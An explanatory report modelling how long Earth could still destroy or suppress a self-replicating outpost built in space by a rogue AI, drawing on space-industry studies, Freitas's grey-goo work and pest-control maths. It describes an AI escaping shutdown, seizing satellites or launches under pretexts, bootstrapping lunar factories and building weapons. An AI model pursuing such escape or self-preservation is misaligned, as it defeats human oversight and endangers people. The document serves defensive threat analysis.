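# Military Action Against a Growing Rogue-AI Outpost in Space: When It Would Be Too Late

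## What an off-Earth foothold is and why it might be attacked

An AI system that escaped human control could, in principle, set up industry in space. Space holds far more energy and raw material than Earth does, and people cannot walk up to the machines there and switch them off. If the AI's equipment could build more equipment, the outpost would grow and might eventually become too large for Earth's militaries to destroy. No such outpost exists, and hardly anyone has written about when one would become too large to destroy or whether governments would act before then. Anyone who wants an answer has to piece it together from work on space industry, weapons and government decisions, and fill the gaps with rough calculations.

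### Terms

Here a *rogue AI* means an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and that they can no longer correct or shut down. A chatbot that deceives its developer is not rogue if the developer can still retrain it, and neither is an autonomous weapon that obeys a hostile government.

A *foothold*, or *outpost*, is equipment beyond Earth, under the rogue AI's control, that can keep working and expand. Expanding is the harder requirement, because the machines have to dig up local material, refine it and turn it into more machines, including more diggers and refineries. A *seed* is the smallest set of equipment that can grow into such a self-expanding industry.

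Most things people put into space would fail this test. A communications satellite can run for years without a visit, but it cannot build another satellite. A rogue AI that took over a thousand of them could do real damage for a while, but it would control fewer each year as they wore out. An orbital data centre (one or more satellites carrying AI chips and the solar panels to power them) is more worrying, because the AI could run copies of itself there. But its chips come from factories on Earth, so it cannot grow on its own.

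A lunar base supplied from Earth is harder to classify. It might mine ice and even smelt metal, but if its motors and electronics arrive by rocket, stopping the rockets stops its growth. How long that remains true depends on the base's *closure*, the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can supply without imports.

The last term, *site*, means a separately located part of the foothold that an attacker must hit separately and that could regrow the rest. Suppose the AI has a complete factory in one lunar crater, a field of solar panels five kilometres away, and a second complete factory on the far side of the Moon. Only the two factories count as sites, because the panels alone could not rebuild a factory.

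A rogue AI could gain a foothold without launching its own seed. It could take control of equipment that people had sent up for their own purposes, or get a company to launch what it wanted under an ordinary pretext. The plans of space agencies and rocket firms are therefore relevant, even though they were not made with a rogue AI in mind.

### Where an outpost could be

Four regions come up repeatedly:

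| Place | Distance from Earth | Typical travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Earth orbit | Under 1,000 km for low orbits, about 36,000 km for geostationary ones | About ten minutes to low orbit, several hours or more to geostationary height |
| The Moon | About 384,000 km | Three to five days |
| Near-Earth asteroids | From nearer than the Moon to several hundred million km, as their orbits carry them around the Sun | Ten months to a little over two years |
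| Main asteroid belt | Roughly 150 to 650 million km | Four to six years for a probe that stops there |

The asteroid figures come from actual missions. NASA's DART spacecraft struck a small asteroid ten months after launch, and OSIRIS-REx took 27 months to reach the asteroid Bennu. The Dawn probe needed nearly four years to reach Vesta, in the main belt between Mars and Jupiter. A weapon could be quicker because it would not have to brake on arrival. Pioneer 10, which flew straight through the belt, entered it less than five months after leaving Earth. None of these times includes preparation. Exploration missions currently take so long to prepare that space agencies cannot visit a target that appears suddenly, according to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026).

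Earth orbit has sunlight but almost no raw material apart from existing satellites. The Moon has rock that contains metals, and ice near its poles, but most of its surface is dark for two weeks at a time. Some asteroids are rich in metal, and others hold water and carbon. Sunlight in the main asteroid belt is between a tenth and a quarter as strong as at Earth, so a factory there would need more solar panels for the same output, or a nuclear reactor.

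### Space activity in late 2026

Nearly all present activity in space is in Earth orbit. *Space Statistics* (2026), by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, counted 16,810 active satellites on 17 September 2026, with a total mass of about 11,300 tonnes. Of these, 11,114 belonged to Starlink, SpaceX's internet network. By 28 November, azmth's tracking site *How Many Satellites Are in Orbit?* (2026) listed 16,931. The European Space Agency's estimate is about a thousand lower, probably because the agency applies a stricter test of whether a satellite still works. The number has grown quickly. According to the UK Defence Journal, a paper by Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a think tank, put it at just over 3,000 five years earlier and projected around 100,000 by 2030.

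Orbital data centres account for much of the planned growth beyond that. On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellite radio frequencies, approved SpaceX's request to launch up to one million of them under the name Starmind. Under the licence, SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*). The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres across and orbit between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). The Secure World Foundation, which studies space policy, lists nine companies with plans of this kind, and Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, has applied to launch 51,600 satellites.

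The hardware so far is much more modest. On 1 October Google launched a refrigerator-sized test satellite carrying four AI chips. Heat is hard to shed in a vacuum, so Google runs the chips for 15 minutes at a time and then lets them cool (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*). On 1 December the chipmaker Nvidia unveiled a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*).

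The Moon has no outpost yet, only plans for one. NASA intends to build a base near the lunar south pole, which Baird's *Moon Base* (2026) presents as humanity's first lunar outpost. The agency announced the plan in March and was still discussing objectives with industry in mid-October, as reported in Aviation Week's *NASA Outlines Moon Base Objectives, Challenges* (2026). According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Life on the moon?*, 21 landings would deliver 4,000 kilograms of cargo by 2029, and another 24 would deliver 60,000 kilograms between 2029 and 2032. The total is less than a sixth of the mass of the International Space Station, and it would all come from Earth.

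In August, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the company would build satellite factories on the Moon, staffed largely by robots, and that this would happen "faster than you think". Kovac (2026), in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, noted that Musk's timelines do not always hold up. Even if this one did, the factories would not yet be able to build more factories. They would, however, put much of the equipment needed for a self-expanding outpost in one place (mining, refining, assembly robots and a power supply), and a rogue AI that seized it would start well ahead of one that had only satellites.

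Nobody has built a factory in space that can copy itself, and the skills such a factory would need are still at the demonstration stage. Stanford University found that only a handful of missions have shown even an early ability to approach another spacecraft and work close to it. Its examples are a small inspection satellite from Astroscale and Northrop Grumman's servicing craft, which extend the lives of ageing satellites. Even on Earth, no single factory makes all of its own machinery from raw ore; only the industrial economy as a whole does.

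### Why an AI might want a foothold

Companies planning data centres in space already cite two of the motives an AI might have for going there. Smith explained that the firms are drawn by the continuous sunlight available to satellites in the right orbit. Quiroz-Gutierrez added the limits on power, water and land on the ground, and the backlash new data centres have met from communities and politicians. An AI that wanted more computing power would have the same reasons to go, and it could act on them on a much larger scale, because Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light.

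Materials are the second motive. Launch prices have fallen to roughly $1,000 per kilogram, according to one estimate Quiroz-Gutierrez cited, but that is still $1 million per tonne. Equipment made from lunar rock wouldn't have to be launched from Earth. It would also be much easier to send elsewhere, since escaping the Moon's gravity takes about a twentieth as much energy per kilogram as escaping Earth's. Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, told Kovac that a lunar satellite factory would probably make economic sense for this reason.

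A rogue AI has one motive for building in space that a company does not, which is to avoid being shut down. An AI with almost any long-term goal will achieve less of it if people switch the AI off, so it has a reason to avoid that. Researchers call this pattern *instrumental convergence*, in which different final goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as staying in operation and gathering resources. On Earth, people can cut the power to a data centre, seize its servers or arrest whoever is helping. With a factory on the Moon, they can instead jam its signals, stop its supplies or send a weapon.

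The motive to build an off-Earth foothold is strongest for an AI that has plans stretching over years, expects people to hunt it down on Earth, and has some way of getting equipment off the planet. An AI that only carries out short tasks has no long-term goal to protect, and one that accepts correction would not try to escape it. Even an AI that wanted to avoid shutdown might find it far easier to hide copies of itself on ordinary computers than to build an industry on another world.

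### Why people might want to destroy it

People would have reason to worry about an outpost long before it had a weapon, because they could not switch it off and would have trouble telling what it was for. A factory in its early stages looks much the same whether it will later make telescopes or missiles. If the outpost kept growing, the longer people watched before attacking, the more they would have to destroy.

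The forum post *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, which its author labels a quick draft, makes a more specific argument. It considers a world with several superintelligent AIs (systems far more capable than any human), some attacking and some defending. The defenders do what their human operators intend, but those operators, such as companies, police forces, armies and governments, may have no mandate to settle space or may not want to. An attacking AI that got into space would then find the resources there unclaimed. It could build a laser with a beam wider than Earth, or send a space rock large enough to cause extinction towards the planet. The author argues that defences confined to Earth could neither ward off such an attack nor recover from it.

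The argument rests on four assumptions:

1. Several powerful AIs exist side by side, because nobody has carried out a "pivotal act", a decisive early move that prevents dangerous rivals from arising.
2. The defending AIs answer to people who do not effectively colonise space.
3. The attacking AI escapes into space.
4. Once there, it can turn what it finds into a decisively large weapon.

If all four assumptions hold, the conclusion follows almost directly, because a "decisively large" weapon is more or less by definition one that the defence cannot beat. The dispute is therefore about the assumptions. One can question the third, for example, by arguing that an AI able to seize a space programme would already have won on Earth.

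The author derives a general rule from the same reasoning, a "minimum viable defense theorem". If mobilising resources can give one side a decisive advantage, then a successful defence must mobilise enough to beat any weapon that somebody could build from the resources it leaves unused. The post lists several possible lessons, including pausing AI development and getting friendly AI into space first.

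A commenter disputed the fourth assumption because structures in space are fragile, and tiny pieces of debris can destroy a satellite. A giant laser would probably depend on something very wide and very thin, so a projectile from Earth might wreck it for a small fraction of what it cost to build. The commenter expected Earth to have the advantage at first and lose it later, because a Dyson swarm (a vast fleet of solar collectors around the Sun) could gather orders of magnitude more energy than anyone can generate on Earth. The author mostly agreed, but thought the argument still held because the AI could build further out.

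To shine on the whole of Earth as strongly as the Sun does, a solar-powered laser at Earth's distance from the Sun would need collectors at least as large as Earth's disc, about 128 million square kilometres, even if it wasted no energy. At an assumed 10 grams per square metre, which is very light for a solar panel, the collectors alone would weigh about 1.3 billion tonnes. That is more than 100,000 times the mass of all the active satellites in McDowell's count. A beam aimed at single cities would take far less equipment, and so might an asteroid, since the rock's own motion supplies the destructive energy. But an asteroid usually takes years to hit Earth after it is pushed.

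So the attacker needs time, which the theorem leaves out. The theorem compares the defence with everything that anyone could ever make from the unclaimed solar system, but Earth would only have to beat what the AI had built by the day the weapons arrived. Early on, that might be a single factory that one good hit would destroy. Much later, Earth could face the situation the author describes, with the AI established in the asteroid belt and Earth's missiles still years away.

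## What it means for the window to close

Weapons take days to years to reach an outpost in space, and an expanding outpost keeps growing in the meantime. Whether a government has enough missiles to destroy the factories on the Moon therefore depends on how many factories there will be when the missiles arrive, not how many there are today. The *window* is the period in which Earth could still destroy the outpost if it chose to. It closes at the last moment when a decision to strike would still deliver enough weapons to destroy the outpost as it will be when they arrive. Earth can still attack after that, but part of the outpost will survive and grow back.

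### Destroying an outpost, holding it down or setting it back

How long Earth can wait to attack depends on what the attack is meant to achieve. *Eradication* means destroying every site from which the outpost could regrow. *Suppression* means striking repeatedly to keep the outpost from growing, without eliminating it. A strike that does neither only delays growth, because the outpost rebuilds what it lost and then resumes growing.

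Public health uses a similar distinction. Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* gives definitions from a 1997 workshop on infectious diseases. Controlling a disease means holding it at an acceptable level, which takes continued effort. Eradicating it means bringing new infections permanently to zero worldwide, as happened with smallpox, after which the effort can stop. Between the two is elimination, where a region has no infections but must keep up its precautions so that the disease does not return. Destroying every site on the Moon would leave Earth in that position if the rogue AI were still running somewhere and could get another seed launched.

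Pest control has a stricter test. Harvey-Samuel, Ant and Alphey (2017), in *Towards the genetic control of invasive species*, cite three conditions for eradicating an invasive animal: people must remove it faster than it reproduces at every population density, no new animals may arrive, and none may be resistant to the method. The density condition matters because the last few animals are usually the hardest to find. Even then, managers cannot observe success directly, so, as the review *Invasive species eradication* explains, they search, find nothing, and estimate the probability that none are left. If an attacker wrongly concluded that an outpost had been destroyed, one overlooked factory, doubling every year, would grow back into a hundred in less than seven years.

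People can disagree widely about what an attack has achieved, as they did after the strikes on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. The Pentagon thought they had set it back one to two years, while the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, Rafael Grossi, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. Five months into a longer campaign in 2026, the main sites were badly damaged, but Iran might still have held enough enriched uranium for up to ten bombs after further processing (Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026)). Satellite images also showed Iran quickly rebuilding underground missile bases, bridges and ports between strikes, even though its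 industry was not doubling every year, as an outpost's might be (The Express Tribune's *Iran rapidly rebuilds missile sites, key infrastructure despite months of airstrikes* (2026)).

### How long eradication stays possible

The following model is an original illustration, not a published result. It uses round numbers to show how the race works, and these are not estimates of any real arsenal or outpost.

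Suppose the outpost starts with N₀ sites and grows at a steady rate g. After t years it has

N₀ · e^(gt)

sites. The doubling time T is ln 2 divided by g, or about 0.69/g. The growth rate here is what remains after breakdowns. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) makes the same point about machines that copy themselves: they keep spreading as long as they replicate faster than they fail.

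Each site takes k effective strikes to destroy. Earth's strike capacity, the number of effective attacks it can deliver in one campaign, starts at W₀ and grows at a rate h, so at time t it is

W₀ · e^(ht).

The response delay d runs from the start of the decision until the weapons arrive, and includes preparation as well as flight. If governments decide at time t, the weapons arrive at time t + d and meet the larger outpost of that date. Eradication is possible only if

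k · N₀ · e^(g(t + d)) ≤ W₀ · e^(ht).

The left side is the number of strikes the outpost will require on arrival day. The right side is what Earth has when it decides, so weapons that it builds during the delay do not count. Taking logarithms and collecting the terms in t gives

(g − h) · t ≤ ln(W₀/(k·N₀)) − g·d.

If the outpost grows faster than Earth's capacity (g greater than h), the window therefore closes at

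**t = [ln(W₀/(k·N₀)) − g·d] / (g − h).**

A negative answer means the window closed before the outpost began to grow. If Earth's capacity grows at least as fast as the outpost, an open window stays open.

Suppose an outpost starts as one site, each site takes two strikes to destroy, and Earth has 200 strikes available and can't add more. Earth can then destroy 100 sites. The outpost grows from one site to 100 in 6.6 doublings, so the window lasts 6.6 doubling times minus the response delay.

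| Doubling time | Three-month delay | One-year delay | Three-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 33 years | 32 years | 30 years |
| One year | 6.4 years | 5.6 years | 3.6 years |
| One month | 3.6 months | Already closed | Already closed |

The doubling time matters more than anything else in the table, but how quickly real equipment could double is an unsettled engineering question. If doubling took five years, governments could deliberate for two decades and still have time to act. An outpost that doubled monthly would have 4,096 sites after a year, so a strike that took a year to arrive would need 8,192 weapons even if governments decided on the first day. In that case governments would have only 6.6 months, less than the ten months NASA's DART spacecraft spent in flight.

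The window also closes while the outpost still looks beatable. With yearly doubling and a one-year delay, the outpost has 50 sites at the last useful moment, and Earth has twice the weapons it would need to destroy them that day. With monthly doubling and a three-month delay, the outpost has 12 or 13 sites, an eighth of what Earth could destroy, so even a lead that large would not justify waiting.

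The time available to decide is counted from when the first site becomes able to expand, not from when somebody notices the outpost. If an outpost that doubled every year went unnoticed for four years, Earth would have about 20 months left to decide in the one-year-delay case.

Even a tenfold increase in weapons extends the window by only 3.3 doublings. With 2,000 weapons instead of 200, Earth could destroy 1,000 sites instead of 100. That would add more than 16 years if the outpost doubles every five years, but only about 100 days if it doubles every month. Finding a way to destroy each site with one strike instead of two would add one doubling. Slowing the outpost's growth is far more effective because it makes every doubling take longer. In the case with yearly doubling and a one-year delay, halving the growth rate would lengthen the window from 5.6 years to 12.3.

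### How hard Earth must strike to hold an outpost down

Suppose Earth strikes every D years. If each strike leaves a fraction F of the foothold, the survivors multiply by 2^(D/T) before the next one. The foothold stops growing only if F · 2^(D/T) is no more than 1, so each strike must destroy at least

1 − 2^(−D/T)

of it. An outpost that doubles every year and takes a strike every two years would quadruple in between, so each strike must destroy 75% of it. With yearly strikes against monthly doubling, the required share is 99.98%. At that level suppression is hardly easier than eradication, and Earth would have to repeat it every year.

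The rule is well known in medicine. Berenbaum (1969), in *Dose-response curves for agents that impair cell reproductive integrity*, derived the same inequality for cancer drugs, which kill a fraction of a tumour at each dose. His example was a mouse leukaemia whose cells double in number about every 13 hours. A daily dose of 11 milligrams of fluorouracil per kilogram of body weight should shrink the leukaemia to a hundred-millionth of its size after 70 doses. Giving three times as much every third day, which keeps the total the same, should let it grow by nearly half between doses. The larger dose kills more cells, but not enough to make up for the longer gap.

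Larger, less frequent attacks can also work better. In the simulations of *Top-down pulses reduce prey population sizes and persistence*, infrequent removals of an invasive species led to eradication more often than frequent ones. Which pattern works better depends on how much more a larger attack destroys. For an outpost, waiting to launch a large salvo would make sense if it overwhelmed the defences, but not if the extra missiles hit sites that Earth had already struck.

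*On rate of increase (r)* estimated that, to stop Australian pest populations growing at their maximum rate, people would have to remove 65% of foxes or 97% of house mice a year. At those growth rates, fox numbers double in about eight months and mouse numbers in about ten weeks. Actual control often removed more foxes than required, but could remove too few mice. *Estimates of maximum annual population growth rates of mammals*, by Hone, Duncan and Forsyth, found that the later a female mammal first breeds, the smaller the share people must remove. For an outpost, the equivalent of age at first breeding is how long a new factory takes before it can build another.

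The window for suppression may close only slightly later than the one for eradication. Suppose Earth can deliver 200 strikes every two years, enough to destroy 100 sites each time, against an outpost that doubles yearly. The outpost quadruples between campaigns, so each campaign must destroy 75% of it to stop it from growing. Earth can therefore suppress at most 133 sites, a number the outpost reaches only five months after it passes 100, the limit for eradication. If Earth could deliver 200 strikes every three months instead, each campaign would have to destroy only 16% of the outpost, and Earth could suppress nearly 630 sites. The window for suppression would then close 2.7 years after the one for eradication, but Earth would have to supply 800 weapons a year.

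In this arithmetic, a small difference in the outpost's size can decide whether Earth wins or loses. If the first of the two-yearly campaigns meets 130 sites, 30 survive and grow to 120. The next campaign leaves 20, which grow to 80, and the third destroys them all. If the first meets 140 sites, 40 survive and grow to 160, then 60 survive and grow to 240, and the outpost escapes. *Top-down pulses* found the same sharp divide when removals came at regular intervals, with each removal rate either always leading to eradication or never doing so. When the timing was random, the odds of eradication rose more gradually with the removal rate. So suppression would seldom settle into a stable stand-off if Earth could find every site. Suppression would last longest if each strike missed roughly the same *share* of the outpost, for instance because some sites were always hidden.

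### What a late strike achieves

The window for a strike meant only to delay the outpost never fully closes, because the outpost must rebuild whatever Earth destroys. But a fixed arsenal destroys a smaller share of the outpost as it grows, and the delay soon becomes too short to matter. The figures below are again for 200 strikes, two per site, and an outpost that doubles every year.

| Sites when the weapons arrive | Sites left | Time to regrow to the earlier size |
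|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | Never |
| 110 | 10 | 3.5 years |
| 200 | 100 | 1 year |
| 1,000 | 900 | 8 weeks |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 5 days |

A strike that destroys 90% of the outpost sets it back only 3.3 doublings, the same delay Earth would gain from having ten times the weapons. The strike could still be worthwhile if Earth used the time to build a larger second strike or find the sites it had missed. With monthly doubling, though, the outpost would be back to its old size in about 100 days, quite possibly before a second strike could arrive.

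### Outposts that grow in other ways

The formula treats growth as a steady increase in the number of sites, but many real outposts would not grow that way, at least at first.

The window can close even if the outpost is a single factory that expands in place, because a larger factory may take more strikes to destroy. Suppose one weapon wrecks everything within 500 metres, and the factory starts as a disc 100 metres in radius. Its area can grow 25-fold, or by 4.6 doublings, before any of it lies outside the blast. After that, the number of strikes needed rises roughly in proportion to its area, and the window closes much as it would if the factory were founding new sites. The definition still works in this case if it compares Earth's weapons with the number of strikes needed rather than the number of sites, which stays at one, but k in the formula must then grow over time.

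Earth can slow an outpost that still depends on imports without firing anything. Suppose the outpost doubles every year but gets its chips from Earth, and has stored enough for two more doublings. If Earth stops the shipments when the outpost has 25 sites, it will grow to 100 and then stall, still small enough for 200 weapons to defeat. After that, Earth loses little by waiting, because the outpost cannot grow and its machines wear out. The deadline for cutting supplies therefore matters most. It falls 4.6 years after the start, a year before the last useful date for deciding to strike if the strike comes a year after the decision. If Earth misses the supply deadline, the outpost can use stored parts to outgrow Earth's arsenal, although wear might eventually shrink it enough to be defeated.

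Growth might also level off, for example when a crater runs out of ice or sunlit ground. If the outpost cannot exceed 80 sites and Earth can destroy 100, the window never closes. A limit above 100 may hardly matter unless it is close to 100. If the outpost doubles yearly at first, the delay is one year and growth slows smoothly towards a limit of 1,000 sites, the window lasts 5.8 years, compared with 5.6 without a limit. With a limit of 110 sites, it lasts 9.1 years.

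However, an outpost that has levelled off would grow quickly again if a strike destroyed only part of it. Berenbaum noted that when a drug cuts back a tumour whose growth has slowed, the surviving cells go back to growing fast. To eliminate the tumour, the treatment must beat its fastest growth rate, not the rate measured before treatment. In the example with a limit of 110, an outpost of 100 sites would grow by about 5% in a year. If a strike cut it to ten sites, it would grow by about 83% in the next year, because almost all of the crater would be free for expansion. A second strike planned around the old growth rate would therefore come far too late.

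### Freitas's race between replicators and defenders

The nearest published analysis concerns microscopic machines on Earth. In 2000 people were debating "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying robots could eat all living things to make more of themselves. Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, called this *ecophagy* and asked whether anyone could detect and stop it in time. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), he argued that every scenario he examined would give early warning, so defenders who had prepared could respond.

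His main argument concerned the heat the robots would release, which he assumed to be about 100 megajoules for every kilogram of new robot. If they grew slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C, which he took to be near the threshold for prompt detection, they would need about 20 months to convert the world's living matter. Faster robots that could copy themselves in 100 seconds would grow unhindered until they had converted about 0.001% of it. Waste heat would then slow them down, and the last 17 doublings would take about seven months.

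Freitas's scenario of airborne robots, "gray dust", comes closer to the window model. These robots would live on sunlight and carbon dioxide and multiply until they blotted out the Sun. Freitas calculated that instruments could detect them when they blocked 1% of sunlight, and that they would block all of it 3.5 hours later. He proposed launching 88 kilograms of net-carrying robots from each of a million places to sweep the atmosphere in about 24 hours. The sweep would take nearly seven times as long as the warning period, but it could still work because the dust would stop growing exponentially once it had used up the sunlight, and the defenders could then catch up. If the dust had kept growing at the earlier rate, it would have doubled about 45 times during a single sweep. An outpost confined to one crater might reach a similar limit, but the crater's limit would not stop an outpost that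 could spread to other worlds.

According to Freitas, defenders can also keep the replicator population constant if they have enough mass. The minimum, as a fraction of the replicators' mass, is the time a defender takes to destroy one replicator divided by the time a replicator takes to copy itself. If destroying takes a hundredth as long as copying, one kilogram of defenders can hold back 100 kilograms of replicators. But Freitas assumes that each defender moves on to the next target. A missile works only once, so Earth would need a steady supply of new ones to do the same job.

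He argued that defenders have three advantages while the replicators are still multiplying. Defenders can manufacture weapons in advance. They can devote themselves entirely to attacking, while the replicators must copy themselves as well as hide or fight. And destroying a complex machine usually takes fewer resources than building one. Once the replicators stopped copying themselves and turned to destruction, only the advance preparation would remain fully effective. He therefore recommended continuous infrared surveillance of Earth, research on defences, and an immediate international moratorium on building hardware that could forage and replicate by itself.

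The programmer Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, welcomed Freitas's numbers but disputed his conclusion. He pointed out that plants already build tissue with less waste heat than Freitas had assumed for the robots. If the robots released 10 megajoules per kilogram instead of 100, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. He also thought Freitas had treated detection as the hard part and defence as fairly easy, and had assumed very advanced defenders but clumsy attackers.

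Finney's objection about defence is the more serious one for a space outpost. Spotting a lunar factory on its first day would not help much if Earth then needed a year to design and launch a weapon. Freitas later put more weight on preparation. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), he and Merkle wrote that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy, and they recommended putting them in place beforehand. In the window model, having weapons ready shortens the response delay. If an outpost doubled monthly, cutting the delay from a year to three months would create a window of 3.6 months where there would otherwise be none.

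## How long the outpost would depend on Earth

Once an outpost reaches full closure, meaning it needs nothing from Earth, governments can no longer stop its growth by cutting off its supplies. Engineers disagree about how soon an outpost could reach full closure, largely because they disagree about computer chips.

Much of the thinking about closure goes back to a study that NASA ran in the summer of 1980, which Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) edited as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. (This is the same Freitas who later analysed grey goo.) The study distinguishes closure of matter, energy and information. Matter is worth splitting in two, which gives four tests:

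- **Materials:** can the outpost get every element it needs from the ground around it?
- **Parts:** can it turn those elements into every component, including the components of the machines that make components?
- **Energy:** can it build and run its own power supply?
- **Information:** can it control all of this without instructions from outside?

An outpost can have the raw materials it needs and still be unable to make the parts. Lunar soil is about a fifth silicon, the main ingredient of chips, but turning purified silicon into a processor takes many more manufacturing steps. The outpost must also make enough of each part, and make it fast enough. If it can build only one motor a month, that rate will limit its growth.

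In 1980, operating without information from Earth looked like one of the harder tests for an outpost. A rogue AI that could run a factory would supply most of the needed information itself. But if the AI ran on Earth and controlled the machines by radio, people could jam the signal. If it ran on the Moon, the outpost would also have to copy the AI's computers.

### Why 95% closure can leave an outpost dependent

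Earlier studies cited by the NASA team found that space factories could reach 90 to 96% closure by mass, although those factories were not designed to copy themselves. The team called the remainder "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are essential to the system.

Suppose a 100-tonne factory is 95% closed. It needs five tonnes of imports to build a copy, and the two factories then need ten tonnes to become four. The tenth doubling alone would take 2,560 tonnes. If Earth instead sent a steady five tonnes a year, the outpost would gain one factory a year however many it already had, so its growth would be linear rather than exponential. If Earth sent nothing, the outpost could still make 95% of each new excavator, but not its controller.

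### NASA's 1980 lunar factory

The 1980 team sketched a "seed" that would land on the Moon, unpack itself into a disc 120 metres across, and grow outwards. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the same design in a shorter paper.

| Part of the seed | Estimated mass (tonnes) | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 | Separates soil into useful elements and compounds |
| Solar canopy | 22 | Supplies power from a roof of solar cells |
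| Fabrication | 0.1–20.4 | Casts and machines parts, makes electronics |
| Paving robots | 12 | Melt soil into slabs for the factory floor |
| Mining robots | 4.4 | Dig, haul and level soil |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4 | Install and fix machines |
| Central computer | 2.2 | Runs the factory |
| Fixed assembly robots | 0.1–1.2 | Put parts together |
| Warehouse, vehicles and navigation beacons | 3 | Store and move parts, guide robots |
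| **Total** | **63–146** | |

The study's best-known figure is that this seed would copy itself by making 100 tonnes of its own components in a year. The team assumed that mass and time as trial values, then estimated what equipment would be needed to meet them. The mass had some basis, since it was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed, and some of the equipment could hardly have been smaller. The year is a "working year", which the study's growth table counts as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory would stand idle during the lunar nights. The robots would also need one working year to set up before any copying began.

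To calculate closure, the team asked how much soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of new factory. For an element n, this *extraction ratio* is

Rₙ = Oₙ / (Eₙ · Iₙ),

where Oₙ is the element's share of the factory's mass, Iₙ is its share of the soil, and Eₙ is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 93%. If the factory processes less soil than Rₙ requires, it gets only a proportional part of the element. Adding up what it gets of every element gives closure by mass.

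Suppose a factory is half iron and 0.1% copper by mass. The soil of the Moon's dark plains is 13.2% iron, so about four kilograms of soil hold enough iron for one kilogram of factory. The soil is only 14 parts per million copper, so getting enough copper takes 75 kilograms. If the factory processes just ten kilograms of soil per kilogram of its own mass, it will have 13% of the copper it needs. If nothing else is short, closure by mass will still be above 99.9%, because the missing copper is less than a thousandth of the factory's mass.

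The team ran the calculation for three recipes. One used the 84 elements in the materials that US industry consumed in the 1970s and needed 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. A shorter list of 28 elements needed 1,631. The team's own simplified factory used 18 elements and needed 45, or 4,500 tonnes of soil for each 100-tonne copy. All three passed 90% closure with 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory, so nearly all the digging goes into the last few per cent. Freitas and Zachary concluded that a designer should either import that remainder or match the factory closely to the local soil.

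These figures cover elements only. To close the gaps in parts, the team proposed listing every component, checking whether the factory could make it, and adding a machine wherever it could not. Each added machine's components then join the list. If each part requires half a new part on average, the list doubles and then stops growing. At 0.9 new parts it grows tenfold, and at one or more it never stops growing. The team thought the list would end, because industry on Earth makes all its own machines, but wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" was unknown. The team also set aside about three tonnes for making electronics, which seems very little for a chip industry. A comparison in the engineer Alex Ellery's *The Machine to End All Machines* (2018) lists the NASA factory's computers as imports.

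### Growing into self-sufficiency

In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) argued that space industry could start with 7.7 tonnes of equipment that cannot copy itself, rather than a complete factory. The equipment consists of five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and some power equipment. It would use lunar material to build a larger but cruder second generation of equipment, with machines 2.5 times as heavy because their alloys would be poor. Later generations would become more sophisticated until they needed nothing from Earth.

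| Generation | New abilities | Electronics from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gases, water, crude alloys, ceramics, solar cells | Complete machines |
| 2 | Larger output, then plastics, rubber and crude electronic components | Boxes of electronics |
| 3 | Circuit boards, casings, simple components | Chips |
| 4 | Large equipment, including lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips | Chips |
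| 5 | Its own chips, and robots for export to the asteroid belt | About 1% of electronics |
| 6 | Everything | None |

The outcome depends heavily on how fast the outpost grows while it still needs imports. In both main cases, each 3D printer can make 0.5 kilograms of parts per hour. If the printers run at full rate, the outpost needs 41 tonnes landed from Earth and ends with 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots. At half that rate, it needs only 12 tonnes over about 20 years and ends with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. It stays near 100 tonnes until it can make its own chips, and only then starts growing quickly. A rogue AI that wanted to avoid attention might well prefer this slower growth. Twelve tonnes is a fifth of the cargo that NASA plans to land between 2029 and 2032, although NASA's cargo will not be this equipment.

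Half a kilogram per hour was a high estimate for the printing rate. Metzger and colleagues noted that commercial printers managed only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms per hour. At that rate, each generation of machines could take up to ten years to build the next. They expected casting parts in moulds to raise the rate to one kilogram per hour. Printing has since become faster. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021) lists an electron-beam machine that prints 3 to 9 kilograms per hour. The landed mass also depends on how fast robots assemble machines. It falls from 41 tonnes to about 12 if they work three times as fast as in the standard case, and rises to 83 if they are three times slower. A capable AI would probably improve robots sooner than anything else in the model.

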